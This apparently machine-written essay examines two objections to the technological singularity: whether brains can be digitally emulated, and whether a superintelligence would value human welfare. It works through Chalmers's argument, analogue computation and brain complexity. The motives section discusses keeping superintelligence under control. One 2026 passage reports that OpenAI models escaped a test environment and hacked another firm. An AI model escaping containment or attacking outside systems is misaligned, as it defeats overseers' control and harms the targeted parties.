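# Two objections to the technological singularity: that human cognition cannot be digitised, and that a superintelligence would not value human welfare

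## The singularity argument and the two doubts about it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which machines start to design machines more intelligent than themselves. Each generation would improve on the last, the improvements would come ever faster, and human intelligence would soon lag far behind. Writers on the subject call this process an intelligence explosion. It would produce a superintelligence, a system that far outperforms the best humans in almost every intellectual domain.

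The first doubt about this picture is that human thought depends on analogue processes so intricate that no digital machine can reproduce them, so machines will never reach the human level from which the explosion would start. The second is that even if a superintelligence does arrive, it would have no reason of its own to keep human beings alive or well.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow. Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought its designers would first have to learn more about the human brain, or human thought.

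In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He extrapolated mainly from the steady improvement of computer hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *The Singularity* (2010) that Kurzweil's forecast for human-level AI relied on an estimate of when engineers could simulate an entire human brain. A proof that nobody can simulate a brain would therefore weaken Kurzweil's version of the idea more than most.

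The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity can be a point at which some quantity becomes infinite. To see how computing speed could do this, suppose that it doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never adds up to more than four years, however many doublings it contains. Chalmers sets out this reasoning but accepts that the laws of physics would end the process well short of infinity. He also separates speed from intelligence, since a faster mind need not be a better one. Vinge had already made this point about a dog. Even if its mind ran at enormous speed for a thousand subjective years, there would be no reason to expect any human insight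 from it. Both doubts concern "singularity" in the sense of Good's explosion of intelligence, with or without an explosion of speed.

### The argument in steps

Chalmers rebuilt Good's reasoning so that an opponent would have to say which part is false. He uses three labels. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

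1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, a far more cautious timescale than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. In 2010 Chalmers said that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings. A nuclear war would count, and so would a general decision not to develop the technology. The definition is narrow because the conclusion would be trivially true if every possible obstacle counted as a defeater.

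Step 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of building intelligent systems that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent ones. Machine learning looks extendible because engineers can refine the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Having children is the current standard way of producing human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend it. Copying a brain has the same limitation, since a better copy is more faithful to the original but no cleverer. Chalmers expects that brain copies would still help, for instance by running on faster hardware or by teaching researchers how thinking works, but going beyond human-level intelligence would require another method.

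Step 3 is Good's explosion. It needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Given that, each machine can build a successor that improves on it by at least as much as it improved on its own maker, and enough repetitions lead to AI++. Further doubts concern the speed of this growth. Chalmers himself raises the possibility that a 10% gain in one generation might yield only 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

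### The emulation argument and the doubt about digital copying

That leaves step 1, the arrival of human-level AI. Chalmers's main support for it is an argument about emulation. Many people have met an emulator in the form of a laptop program that plays the games of an old console: the program imitates the console's inner workings closely enough for the games to run more or less as they used to. A brain emulation would do the same for a brain, simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate behaviour. The argument has three premises:

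(i) The brain is a machine.

(ii) Before long, people will be able to emulate that machine.

(iii) An emulation of it would be AI.

(iv) So AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean only a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways, as the parts of a heart do. He bases premise (ii) on the claims that a simulation can follow the smallest physical processes to any desired accuracy and that simulating those processes is enough to emulate any machine. Premise (iii) holds almost by definition if intelligence depends only on what a system does.

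The doubt about digital copying is a denial of premise (ii), and stating it requires three terms: analogue, digital and computable. A mercury thermometer is analogue because its column can stand at any height within its range, and the height varies continuously with the temperature. A digital thermometer can show 37.2 or 37.3 but nothing in between, because it uses a finite set of symbols and moves between them in discrete steps. A quantity is computable if a digital computer could calculate it to any chosen precision by following a step-by-step procedure. The square root of 2 is computable because, although its decimals never end, a simple method can produce as many of them as needed.

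An analogue quantity can therefore be computable too. Anyone who objects that the brain is analogue also has to claim that even the finest digital approximation would leave out something thought depends on. Those who appeal to the brain's complexity object differently. They accept that a simulation may be possible in principle, but deny that people will ever have enough knowledge or computing power to carry one out.

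Other critics have attacked the remaining premises. In 1961, J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, to argue that human minds surpass any machine, which would make premise (i) false. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that any computational machine could emulate human thinking, the claim closest to the one at issue here. John Searle and Ned Block accepted for the sake of argument that an emulation might behave like a person, but denied that it would therefore have a mind. Chalmers thinks all of these objections fail, in part because an AI need not be a classical computer. He finds it hardest to rule out a strong form of dualism, on which something non-physical helps control the brain. He sees little evidence for this view but does not regard the matter as settled.

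Vinge took this family of doubts seriously. He wrote that "we might never see a Singularity" if Penrose or Searle is right, or if single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, as some had conjectured. In the second case, the computers of 1993 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. He pictured a future of very powerful hardware in which nothing ever "wakes up".

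Even a complete refutation of premise (ii) would leave step 1 with some support, because Chalmers offers a second argument, from evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so humans, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. A critic might reply that evolution needed enormous luck or a history too long and tangled to repeat. But the argument does not depend on copying a brain. To block step 1 altogether, a critic has to show that no machine of any design that people could build will match human thinking, which is much harder than showing that no digital machine can copy a brain.

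### The doubt about motives

None of the four steps is about a superintelligence's goals, so somebody could accept every premise and still expect a catastrophe. The doubt about motives doesn't challenge the argument itself, but it does challenge the hope, often attached to the conclusion, that a superintelligence would benefit humanity. Chalmers lists an end to poverty and a cure for all known diseases among the benefits that an intelligence explosion might bring, and he lists the end of the human race among the dangers. Inferring the benefits from "there will be AI++" requires a further premise about the machine's goals.

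A final goal is something wanted for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is wanted because it helps achieve another goal. If a woman catches a bus to visit her brother, seeing him is a final goal and catching the bus is an instrumental one, which she would drop if he moved in next door. People who doubt that a superintelligence would value human welfare claim that human welfare need not be among its final goals. If it were merely an instrumental goal, the superintelligence would look after people only as long as they were useful to it.

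Chalmers's own analysis gives some reason to think the further premise needs an argument. An explosion in one ability increases other capacities only to the extent that they correlate with it, and he finds such a correlation more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. He adds that intelligence might correlate with skill at calculation, and rather less with wisdom. His examples do not include concern for other beings, but the same question arises for it.

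Good had conceded the point in 1965. In his best-known sentence, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The benefit therefore depends on docility, and Good's reasoning does not show that intelligence would make a machine docile. Chalmers ends his quotation of the passage just before this condition, and Thorstad stops a sentence earlier. Vinge quoted the passage in full and complained that Good had not followed it up. Vinge thought such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

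The doubt about motives can also lead to two of the defeaters on Chalmers's list, disinclination and active prevention. If enough people came to believe that a superintelligence would not care about them, they might refuse to build one. Vinge thought such a refusal hopeless, because every advance in automation brings such an advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took the opposite view in November 2026. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", and he criticised his own industry for the "lazy thinking" that treats superintelligence as inevitable.

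### The claims of 2026

During 2026 several AI industry leaders announced that the singularity had begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity" in a podcast released in July, days after his company disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another firm (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund meeting on 17 October that "the singularity is here", citing Vinge, and published the lecture in *Import AI 477* (2026). In November an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpoge, announced that he had worked out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859, with the company's model, Claude. Elon Musk took it as a sign that superintelligence had arrived, but Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief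 AI scientist, answered that there is still no fully self-driving car, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

Part of this disagreement is about what "singularity" means. Clark means that AI is speeding up science as a whole, while Good and Vinge required a machine that surpasses any human. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, a reply to the summer's claims, Gary Marcus complains that the executives never define the term, and he tries out several definitions himself. For Good's definition, he lists ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and says current systems can do two at most. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the comparison itself, saying there is "no single ladder that humans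 and machines are climbing" (quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*). Chalmers anticipated that objection. He wrote that his argument doesn't need a general measure of intelligence if machines can use some narrower ability, such as programming, to build successors with more of that ability. There is now some evidence of such a loop. According to an opinion column in The Business Times, *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), the independent research organisation METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year before, and that the cause was the AI's own growing help with the work rather than extra computing power. But human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, which is why VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*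 (2026) does not declare a singularity, even though it describes the Riemann proof as machine-verified.

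## Whether analogue signals put the brain beyond digital copying

The analogue objection to brain emulation is that nerve cells work with smoothly varying quantities, which a digital machine must round. How much the rounding matters depends on how nerve cells use those quantities.

### How a neuron signals

At rest, the inside of a neuron (a nerve cell) is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. Other neurons change this voltage at junctions called synapses, where they release a chemical, a neurotransmitter, that opens channels in the cell's membrane and lets charged atoms through. A single synapse usually shifts the voltage by less than a millivolt. The shifts fade as they spread through the cell's branches, and they add up or cancel out where they meet. These shifts are graded, meaning that the voltage can take any value within its range, like the height of the mercury in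 a thermometer.

If the voltage rises far enough, typically by 15 or 20 millivolts, the neuron fires. Its voltage jumps by about 100 millivolts and falls back within a millisecond or two. This pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon, the cell's output fibre, and makes the synapses at the far end release neurotransmitter. Spikes are all-or-none, so a stronger input doesn't produce a taller spike, though it may produce the next one sooner. Eliasmith (2000), in *Is the Brain Analog or Digital?*, adds that slight deviations in a spike's shape don't seem to affect the release of neurotransmitter. Later experiments found exceptions. Alle and Geiger (2006), in *Combined Analog and Action Potential Coding in Hippocampal Mossy Fibers*, recorded from axons in the rat brain and found that small graded voltages can travel along them and change how much neurotransmitter a spike releases.

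Because spikes are so alike, most of the information they carry must lie in their number and timing. Pressing harder on the skin, for instance, makes touch-sensitive neurons fire faster. Sometimes the exact timing matters as well as the rate, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives smell as a likely case. The gap between two spikes can have any length, so timing is continuous even though the spikes themselves are uniform. Some neurons, such as the light-sensitive cells of the human retina, don't spike and instead pass graded voltages to their neighbours.

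Chemicals such as dopamine, serotonin and various hormones also act more widely and slowly, reaching many cells and changing how readily they fire, or how strongly their synapses work, for seconds or much longer. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, counts hundreds of types of neuron and over a hundred types of neurotransmitter. Each such chemical is made up of whole molecules, but there are so many that physiologists treat its concentration as continuous.

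### Digital, analogue or neither

Because a neuron either fires a spike or doesn't, some early researchers concluded that the brain was a digital machine. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled neurons as switches that carry out logical operations. But other kinds of computer were already in use. *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* recounts that Turing was familiar with differential analysers, later known as analogue computers, which solved equations by integrating continuous functions. By 1951 the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, were arguing heatedly about whether the brain was more like a digital or an analogue machine.

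Eliasmith thinks the argument lasted so long because people were describing the brain at different levels. He separates discreteness in state, where a system's value is always at or very near a multiple of some fixed step, from discreteness in time, where the system changes only at or near the ticks of a regular clock. A neuron's output looks discrete in state, since the neuron either spikes or doesn't, but it isn't discrete in time, since spikes don't follow a regular clock. Whether something counts as discrete also depends on the scale. Electric charge comes in indivisible units at the quantum level, but people studying neurons treat it as continuous.

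He himself concludes that the brain is digital at the level that explains cognition, mainly because noise limits how many different values a neural signal can convey. He also argues that brain regions have to send each other messages, and that analogue signals are hard to transmit intact. The step from noise to "digital" is doubtful, because noise also limits what a vinyl record can convey, and a vinyl record is analogue. But noise does mean that a finite description can capture everything usable in the signal, which is all that copying the brain requires.

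The brain can be called analogue because its voltages are graded, or because it fits a different definition. Campero and colleagues report the philosopher Corey Maley's view that a representation is analogue if its magnitude rises and falls with the magnitude it represents. The touch neuron that fires faster under greater pressure fits this definition, even though its spikes are separate events. *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022) maintains that the brain does compute, but that neurons may do so in this analogue way. Edge's *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name* argues from evolution that, until people built digital computers, nature used digital codes to store information, as in DNA, but analogue processes to control behaviour.

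Piccinini and Bahar (2013), in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, argue that neural computation is neither analogue nor digital but a distinct kind that needs its own mathematics. Analogue computation needs continuous signals, and digital computation needs strings of digits. The rate of a spike train can vary smoothly, but the train consists of separate pulses, so it isn't a continuous signal. It isn't a string of digits either, because each place in a string such as 0110 holds one symbol from a fixed set, and a spike train has no fixed places.

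If the brain were digital, someone trying to copy it would need to find its code, and the copy could in principle be exact. If it is analogue, a digital copy has to be an approximation. If Piccinini and Bahar are right, the builder can't simply borrow the theory of digital or analogue computers and may have to work out which features of a spike train matter. None of these classifications rules out a digital simulation, since forecasters already use digital computers to simulate the weather, which isn't digital.

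Piccinini denies that the brain is digital but still thinks its computations could run in something other than a brain. The features of spikes that make a functional difference, such as their frequency and timing, are largely independent of the voltages, ions and chemicals that produce them, so other media could have the same features. As support, he cites artificial neural networks, which he says use continuous representations and process language far better than older programs built on strings of symbols. Engineers run these networks on digital chips that round every number. The networks are much simpler than brains, but they show that a computation conceived as non-digital can still work when a digital machine approximates it.

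### The objection and Kurzweil's reply

The analogue objection to digital copying can now be set out in steps:

1. Human thought depends on quantities in the brain that vary continuously.
2. A digital machine can represent such a quantity only by rounding it to one of a finite set of values.
3. Rounding leaves something out.
4. Some of what rounding leaves out is essential to thought.
5. So no digital machine can reproduce human thought.

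The first three steps are hard to dispute, at least if "depends on" means only that the quantities play some part. Whether the argument succeeds depends almost entirely on step 4, which has to be true however finely the machine rounds.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil answered what he called "the criticism from analog processing", made by critics such as the zoologist Thomas Ray, who accused him of ignoring the special nature of the digital medium. Kurzweil's first answer was that machines can be analogue too. An ordinary transistor is essentially an analogue device, and becomes digital only when a circuit compares its output with a threshold. The engineer Carver Mead had built silicon circuits that were modelled on those of mammalian brains and combined digital control with analogue processing. Kurzweil saw a significant gain in efficiency from copying the brain's analogue methods.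 According to Eliasmith, analogue chips of this type, used for artificial retinas and inner ears, packed 10 to 100 times as much computing power into a given area as digital ones and used much less electricity.

This answer is a problem for Kurzweil only if the singularity has to be digital, and neither Good's nor Chalmers's argument requires that. If analogue hardware turned out to be necessary, engineers could try to build it. A critic would then need a further reason why the hardware had to be alive or made of cells.

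Kurzweil's second answer directly disputes step 4. He claimed that digital methods can do anything analogue methods can, and do it just as well, because a computer can imitate an analogue process using floating-point numbers. Like scientific notation, these store a fixed number of significant digits and a scale, so they can represent both very large and very small quantities. He added that an analogue machine may be unable to imitate a digital one. But he gave little argument that rounding is harmless. Imitating the brain to "any desired level of accuracy" is possible only if some achievable level is enough, and that depends on how precise the brain's own signals are.

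### Sampling and rounding one signal

Suppose the voltage in one branch of a neuron varies over a range of 20 millivolts and has a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz, meaning it contains no frequencies above that. Suppose also that the signal has 100 times the power of the random noise in it. This is a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, since every 10 decibels represents a factor of ten in power. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from a particular cell.

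Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how much information such a signal can carry. For a bandwidth B and a signal-to-noise power ratio SNR, with noise of the standard random kind, the limit is

B log₂(1 + SNR) = 1,000 × log₂(101) ≈ 6,700 bits per second.

The voltage can take infinitely many values, but the noise makes close neighbours impossible to tell apart, so the amount of information is finite.

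To digitise the signal, a computer measures it at regular moments and rounds each measurement. By the sampling theorem, a little over 2,000 measurements a second are enough to reconstruct exactly a signal with no frequencies above 1,000 Hz, so only the rounding has to lose information. With 8 bits per measurement, there are 256 levels about 0.08 millivolts apart, so the rounding error is at most 0.04 millivolts and typically about 0.02. If the signal is a smooth wave that fills the whole range, the noise already in it is typically about 0.7 millivolts, some thirty times the typical rounding error. In terms of power, the rounding noise is about 50 decibels below the signal, while the existing noise is only 20 decibels below it.

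Rounding would therefore lower the limit of 6,700 bits a second by one or two bits. A signal with rare tall peaks would lose somewhat more, because it would leave much of the range unused most of the time, but a couple of extra bits per measurement would make up for that. The same approach works for spike times. If a neuron's spikes shift by about a millisecond when the same stimulus is repeated, a clock that ticks every 0.01 milliseconds will misplace each spike by at most 0.005 milliseconds. Some auditory circuits time their spikes much more precisely and would need a faster clock.

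So a computer can record a single noisy signal with less error than the signal already contains. This defeats any version of step 4 that treats rounding as fatal in itself. It doesn't establish that a whole simulated brain would work, because billions of neurons feed into one another, and small errors can grow in a chaotic system. Rounding errors can also be systematic, whereas noise tends to average out. For example, a synapse might strengthen very slightly each time a person practises a tune. If every increase is smaller than half a rounding step, a simulation that always rounds to the nearest step will discard each one, and the synapse will never change. Programmers can prevent this by storing slow-changing quantities with more digits or by rounding up and down at random in the right proportions, but they have to know which quantities are at risk.

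The philosopher Whit Schonbein has developed the point about noise into a general argument, which Shores (2009) summarises. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg use it to support simulating cognition digitally. An analogue system outdoes a digital one only if noise is irrelevant, so that infinitely fine differences remain usable, or if noise is necessary and contributes to the system's processing. Schonbein denies both. He argues against the idea that noise is necessary by pointing out that psychology explains actions through generalisations, for example that people who want something and think they know where it is will try to go there. Shores explains that no such generalisation would be possible if noise determined what people did.

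That reply is too hasty, because generalisations can be statistical. For example, a person might go to the fridge nine times out of ten. A simpler reply is that if thinking needs noise, a programmer can add it with a random-number generator. An opponent would then have to show that the brain's noise has some property that no such generator could match.

### Networks with infinitely precise weights

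A stronger form of the objection is that analogue processes can compute things no digital machine could, however precise. Eliasmith lists several supporters of such ideas, including the philosopher Paul Churchland, who thought digital machines might be severely limited because they have access only to rational numbers, or fractions. Most real numbers, such as π, aren't fractions.

The standard for what digital machines can do is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that Alan Turing described in 1936. He proved that it cannot solve some well-defined problems. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever. No single procedure gives the right answer for every program.

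Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag's *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994) describes a theoretical machine made of simple units connected in loops, where each connection has a weight that determines how strongly one unit affects another. The network can compute exactly what a Turing machine can if the weights are fractions, and more if they can be any real numbers.

The extra power comes from the digits of the weights. If all possible programs were numbered, a weight written in binary could have a first digit that is 1 if the first program halts and 0 if it doesn't, a second digit that does the same for the second program, and so on. A network containing this weight could "solve" the halting problem by reading off the right digit. But its builder would have to set the weight exactly, and no computer could supply the digits. The network would also have to read them, and distinguishing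 the hundredth binary digit requires a precision of about one part in 10³⁰. The best atomic clocks are precise to around one part in 10¹⁸, and synapses are far less precise.

In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (1998), Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that even an arbitrarily small amount of noise removes the advantage, reducing such a network to the power of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Their model covers networks of spiking neurons as well as simpler artificial ones. A finite automaton is weaker than a Turing machine, so noisy neurons of this kind can't solve any problem that a Turing machine can't, and a digital computer with enough memory can do whatever they do. But the number of states might be astronomically large, and the theorem doesn't show that anyone could build the digital equivalent.

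### An uncomputable wave

Other critics look to physics for a process that a computer can't simulate. The classic example is a theorem by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards. Their 1981 paper, *The Wave Equation with Computable Initial Data Such That Its Unique Solution Is Not Computable*, constructs a wave in three-dimensional space whose starting shape a computer can calculate to arbitrary precision. The wave evolves according to the ordinary equation for sound or light. After a fixed time it has a definite, continuous shape that no computer program can calculate to arbitrary precision, so a tank of air could apparently compute something a computer can't.

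Campero and colleagues cite this work as showing that analogue computers can solve some equations that discrete systems can't. They leave open whether brains do this, and whether consciousness would depend on it if they did. Their reading of the theorem goes too far, because the result relies on an unusual starting wave. The later height of the wave at a given point depends on both the heights and the slopes of the starting wave. Pour-El and Richards chose a starting wave with ever finer wrinkles, so that a program can calculate its heights but not its slopes.

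Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong (2002) showed that the result depends on this choice in *Is Wave Propagation Computable or Can Wave Computers Beat the Turing Machine?* A computer can calculate the later wave if the starting wave has continuous slopes and the computer receives those slopes along with the heights. It can also do so for rougher waves if the measure of error includes slopes as well as heights. They concluded that the 1981 theorem probably doesn't help anyone build a wave computer that beats a Turing machine. An engineer would have to create wrinkles at every scale, however small, which no medium made of atoms allows. Nobody has found a process in the brain that resembles the construction.

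### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose tried to show from mathematics, rather than neuroscience, that the mind does something uncomputable. They relied on Kurt Gödel's discovery that a consistent formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules that never leads to a contradiction, can't prove its own consistency if it can express arithmetic. A computer that proves theorems works by such a system. Lucas and Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that the system is consistent, and so knows a truth that the computer can't prove. Since this holds for any such computer, they concluded that no computer can be equivalent to the mathematician.

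The main reply, which Hilary Putnam gave in *Minds and Machines* (1960), is that the mathematician hasn't shown that the system is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows that if the system is consistent, a certain sentence it can't prove is true. The computer can prove that conditional statement too. To outdo the computer, the mathematician must know that the system is consistent. People can be confident of this for simple systems, but a program that matched a human brain would be so complicated that nobody could tell by reading it that it never contradicts itself. Human mathematicians also make mistakes, so they may not correspond to a consistent system.

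Kurzweil similarly argued that people can't solve problems like the halting problem in general any more than machines can. People make educated guesses in particular cases, and machines can too. To support the argument, Lucas or Penrose would need an example of a person reliably solving a class of problems that no program can solve, and there isn't one.

### Counting conscious states

A more recent attempt to prove that the brain isn't digital relies on its storage capacity. In *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*, Knight (2025) estimates how much information it takes to specify a conscious state and concludes that this is more than a brain can hold.

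Knight begins with a "stimulus frame", the smallest consciously distinguishable unit of sensation from all the senses together. He allows 25,000 bits for vision, 320 for hearing, 40 each for smell and taste, and 150,000 for touch. The total is about 175,000 bits, which he rounds up to 200,000. At 15 frames a second, a life of 100 years contains 47.3 billion frames, or 9.46 × 10¹⁵ bits. He estimates the brain's capacity by multiplying 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each and 4.7 bits per synapse, which gives 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits. On these figures, storing a lifetime of frames would take 3.4 times the brain's capacity.

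Knight adds up a whole lifetime because he thinks conscious states depend on the past. Someone who tastes red wine after drinking red wine enjoys it as before, but someone who was drinking white wine a moment earlier is surprised. The taste is the same but the experience differs, so the present frame isn't enough to specify the experience. Knight infers that specifying it also takes the previous frame, and the one before that, all the way back. He holds that this is true even if the person remembers none of the earlier frames and they affect the present experience only very slightly.

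This inference is wrong. If a performer lines up a red, a blue and a green cup and shuffles them by swapping two at a time, the final arrangement after a thousand swaps depends on every swap. Leaving out any one of them, or reversing the order of two different consecutive swaps, would have produced a different arrangement. Yet three cups have only six possible arrangements, so three bits are enough to record the result. By Knight's rule, the arrangement after a thousand swaps would require at least a thousand times as much information as a single swap. The information needed to specify a state depends on how many states are possible, not on how many histories could have led to it.

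A digital machine can depend on its past in this way by combining each new input with its current state and keeping only the result. In the wine example, it would need to remember what was in the glass a moment ago. To reach 9.46 × 10¹⁵ bits, Knight would have to show that practically every possible sequence of sensations over a century leaves a person in a different conscious state. He offers no experiment that comes close to showing this. He compares life to a film whose last scene affects viewers differently because of what came before, but an ending can move viewers without every possible arrangement of the earlier frames leaving them in a different state.

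Knight's result also depends heavily on how he counts touch, which accounts for about 85% of the frame. He counts it in full, as though each of 15,000 patches of skin varied independently of its neighbours, but he allows for compression in vision, where his figure is about 2,000 times smaller than the raw data in a high-definition picture. If he compressed touch by a factor of only ten, the lifetime total would fall to about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ bits, which is within the capacity he gives the brain. Even without that change, his requirement grows with every frame and doesn't exceed the brain's capacity until the age of about thirty, so his argument doesn't rule out a digital brain in anyone younger.

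Even if the count were right, it would not favour analogue brains over digital ones. Knight assumes that different conscious states need physically different brain states, so a shortage of distinguishable brain states is a problem for any theory on which the brain produces consciousness. He concedes that current estimates of the brain's capacity might be badly wrong, which makes his argument much weaker than the proof he announces. Nor would the shortage stop a computer from copying a brain, because a computer can be larger than a brain. His lifetime total is about 1.2 petabytes, and large data centres hold many times that. His figure of 4.7 bits per synapse even supports the case for digital copying. It comes from a study by Bartol and colleagues of synapses in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, which found about 26 distinguishable levels of strength, and a digital machine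 can record 26 levels with five bits.

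## Whether the brain is too complex to model

Even if rounding a single nerve signal does no harm, small errors could grow as they pass among the brain's billions of neurons. Some critics conclude that nobody will ever have a usable mathematical description of the whole system for a computer to run.

The fullest statement of this objection is Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Jobst Landgrebe has a background in medicine and biochemistry and founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They hold that thought is entirely physical, with no soul involved, but that people lack the mathematics to apply physical laws to a brain and always will. The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument and adds a chapter on the status of physics.

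### The argument premise by premise

The target is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Landgrebe and Smith define it as a machine that is at least as intelligent as human beings, or that copes about as well as they do with the problems of the world around them. Lightly reworded, the argument runs:

1. Building an AGI requires technology with an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
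2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour, people need a mathematical model that can predict that behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. So nobody can emulate it, and AGI is impossible.

They then extend the conclusion to the singularity. They argue that an intelligence explosion would need human help, at least in its early stages, and that the machine behind it would have to persuade people to provide that help. Only an AGI could do this, so without AGI there is no singularity. In Chalmers's terms, they deny the first step, the arrival of human-level AI.

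Premise 1 follows from the definition. Premise 2 is contentious, since engineers might build an intelligent machine that works nothing like a brain. But the claim that nobody can copy a brain rests on premises 3, 4 and 5, not on premise 2.

Landgrebe and Smith say that the model in premise 4 would have to be "adequate and synoptic". Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, explains that a model meets this standard if its predictions are accurate enough to be reliable in the context where someone needs them. Landgrebe and Smith mainly use "impossible" to mean mathematically impossible, and one of their examples is a program that solves the halting problem. This differs from technical impossibility, where present technology can't do something, and physical impossibility, where doing it would break a law of nature. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine,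 and they think engineers will never match even the general intelligence of a crow.

### Seven features of complex systems

A pendulum clock has a fixed set of parts, a few equations describe how they move, and little that happens outside the case makes any difference. Landgrebe and Smith call anything of this kind a logic system. They contrast it with complex systems, to which they ascribe seven features:

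1. The make-up of the system evolves. Shops on a high street open and close, and occasionally a new kind of shop appears. In a brain, synapses form and disappear.
2. What the parts do to one another depends on what kind of parts they are. Astronomers can work out how the planets pull on one another from their masses and positions. In a living cell, by contrast, a molecule called ATP supplies a phosphate group, an enzyme called a kinase transfers it, and a protein receives it and starts to behave differently.
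3. Several forces overlap. In a human body, gravity pulls blood towards the feet and electromagnetic forces drive the chemistry of the heartbeat. The strong nuclear force holds atomic nuclei together, while the weak one makes a little of the body's potassium decay.
4. The system is non-ergodic, which means that one case, however long anyone watches it, may not reveal the average over all cases. A marble in a gently shaken egg box stays in the cup where it landed.
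5. Energy from outside drives the system. A pan of soup churns for as long as the hob is on, and then cools and settles.
6. The system depends on its context, and the border between the two keeps moving. An apple is part of the surroundings at noon, but by evening some of it is part of the person who ate it.
7. The system is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start become large ones later. If two double pendulums, each made by hanging one pendulum from the end of another, start a hair's breadth apart in a high position, they are soon swinging quite differently.

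In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, Simon (2023) calls a system "fully complex" if it has all seven features, and gives the weather and the stock market as examples. Forecasters nevertheless predict the weather several days ahead, so the features don't rule out every useful model. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) points out that Landgrebe and Smith also describe complex systems as ones that nobody can model reliably enough for use in technology. If that is part of the definition, premise 4 is true almost automatically, but premise 5 becomes much harder to establish, because showing that the brain has the seven features would no longer be enough. Rapaport adds that the textbook Landgrebe and Smith rely on for the theory of complex systems calls such systems "algorithmic".

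Most of the seven features make the brain laborious to model but give no obvious reason why modelling must fail. Only chaos and non-ergodicity might provide such a reason.

### Chaos in one line of arithmetic

The logistic map is a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into another:

x → 4x(1 − x)

Starting from 0.3, the next values are 0.84, 0.5376, about 0.994 and about 0.022, and they keep jumping about without settling down. Suppose a second run starts from 0.3000000001, an error of one part in ten billion. The error roughly doubles at each step. The two runs differ by about one part in ten million after ten steps, one part in ten thousand after twenty, and a tenth after thirty. By about step 33 the error is as large as the whole range, and the second run is useless for predicting the first.

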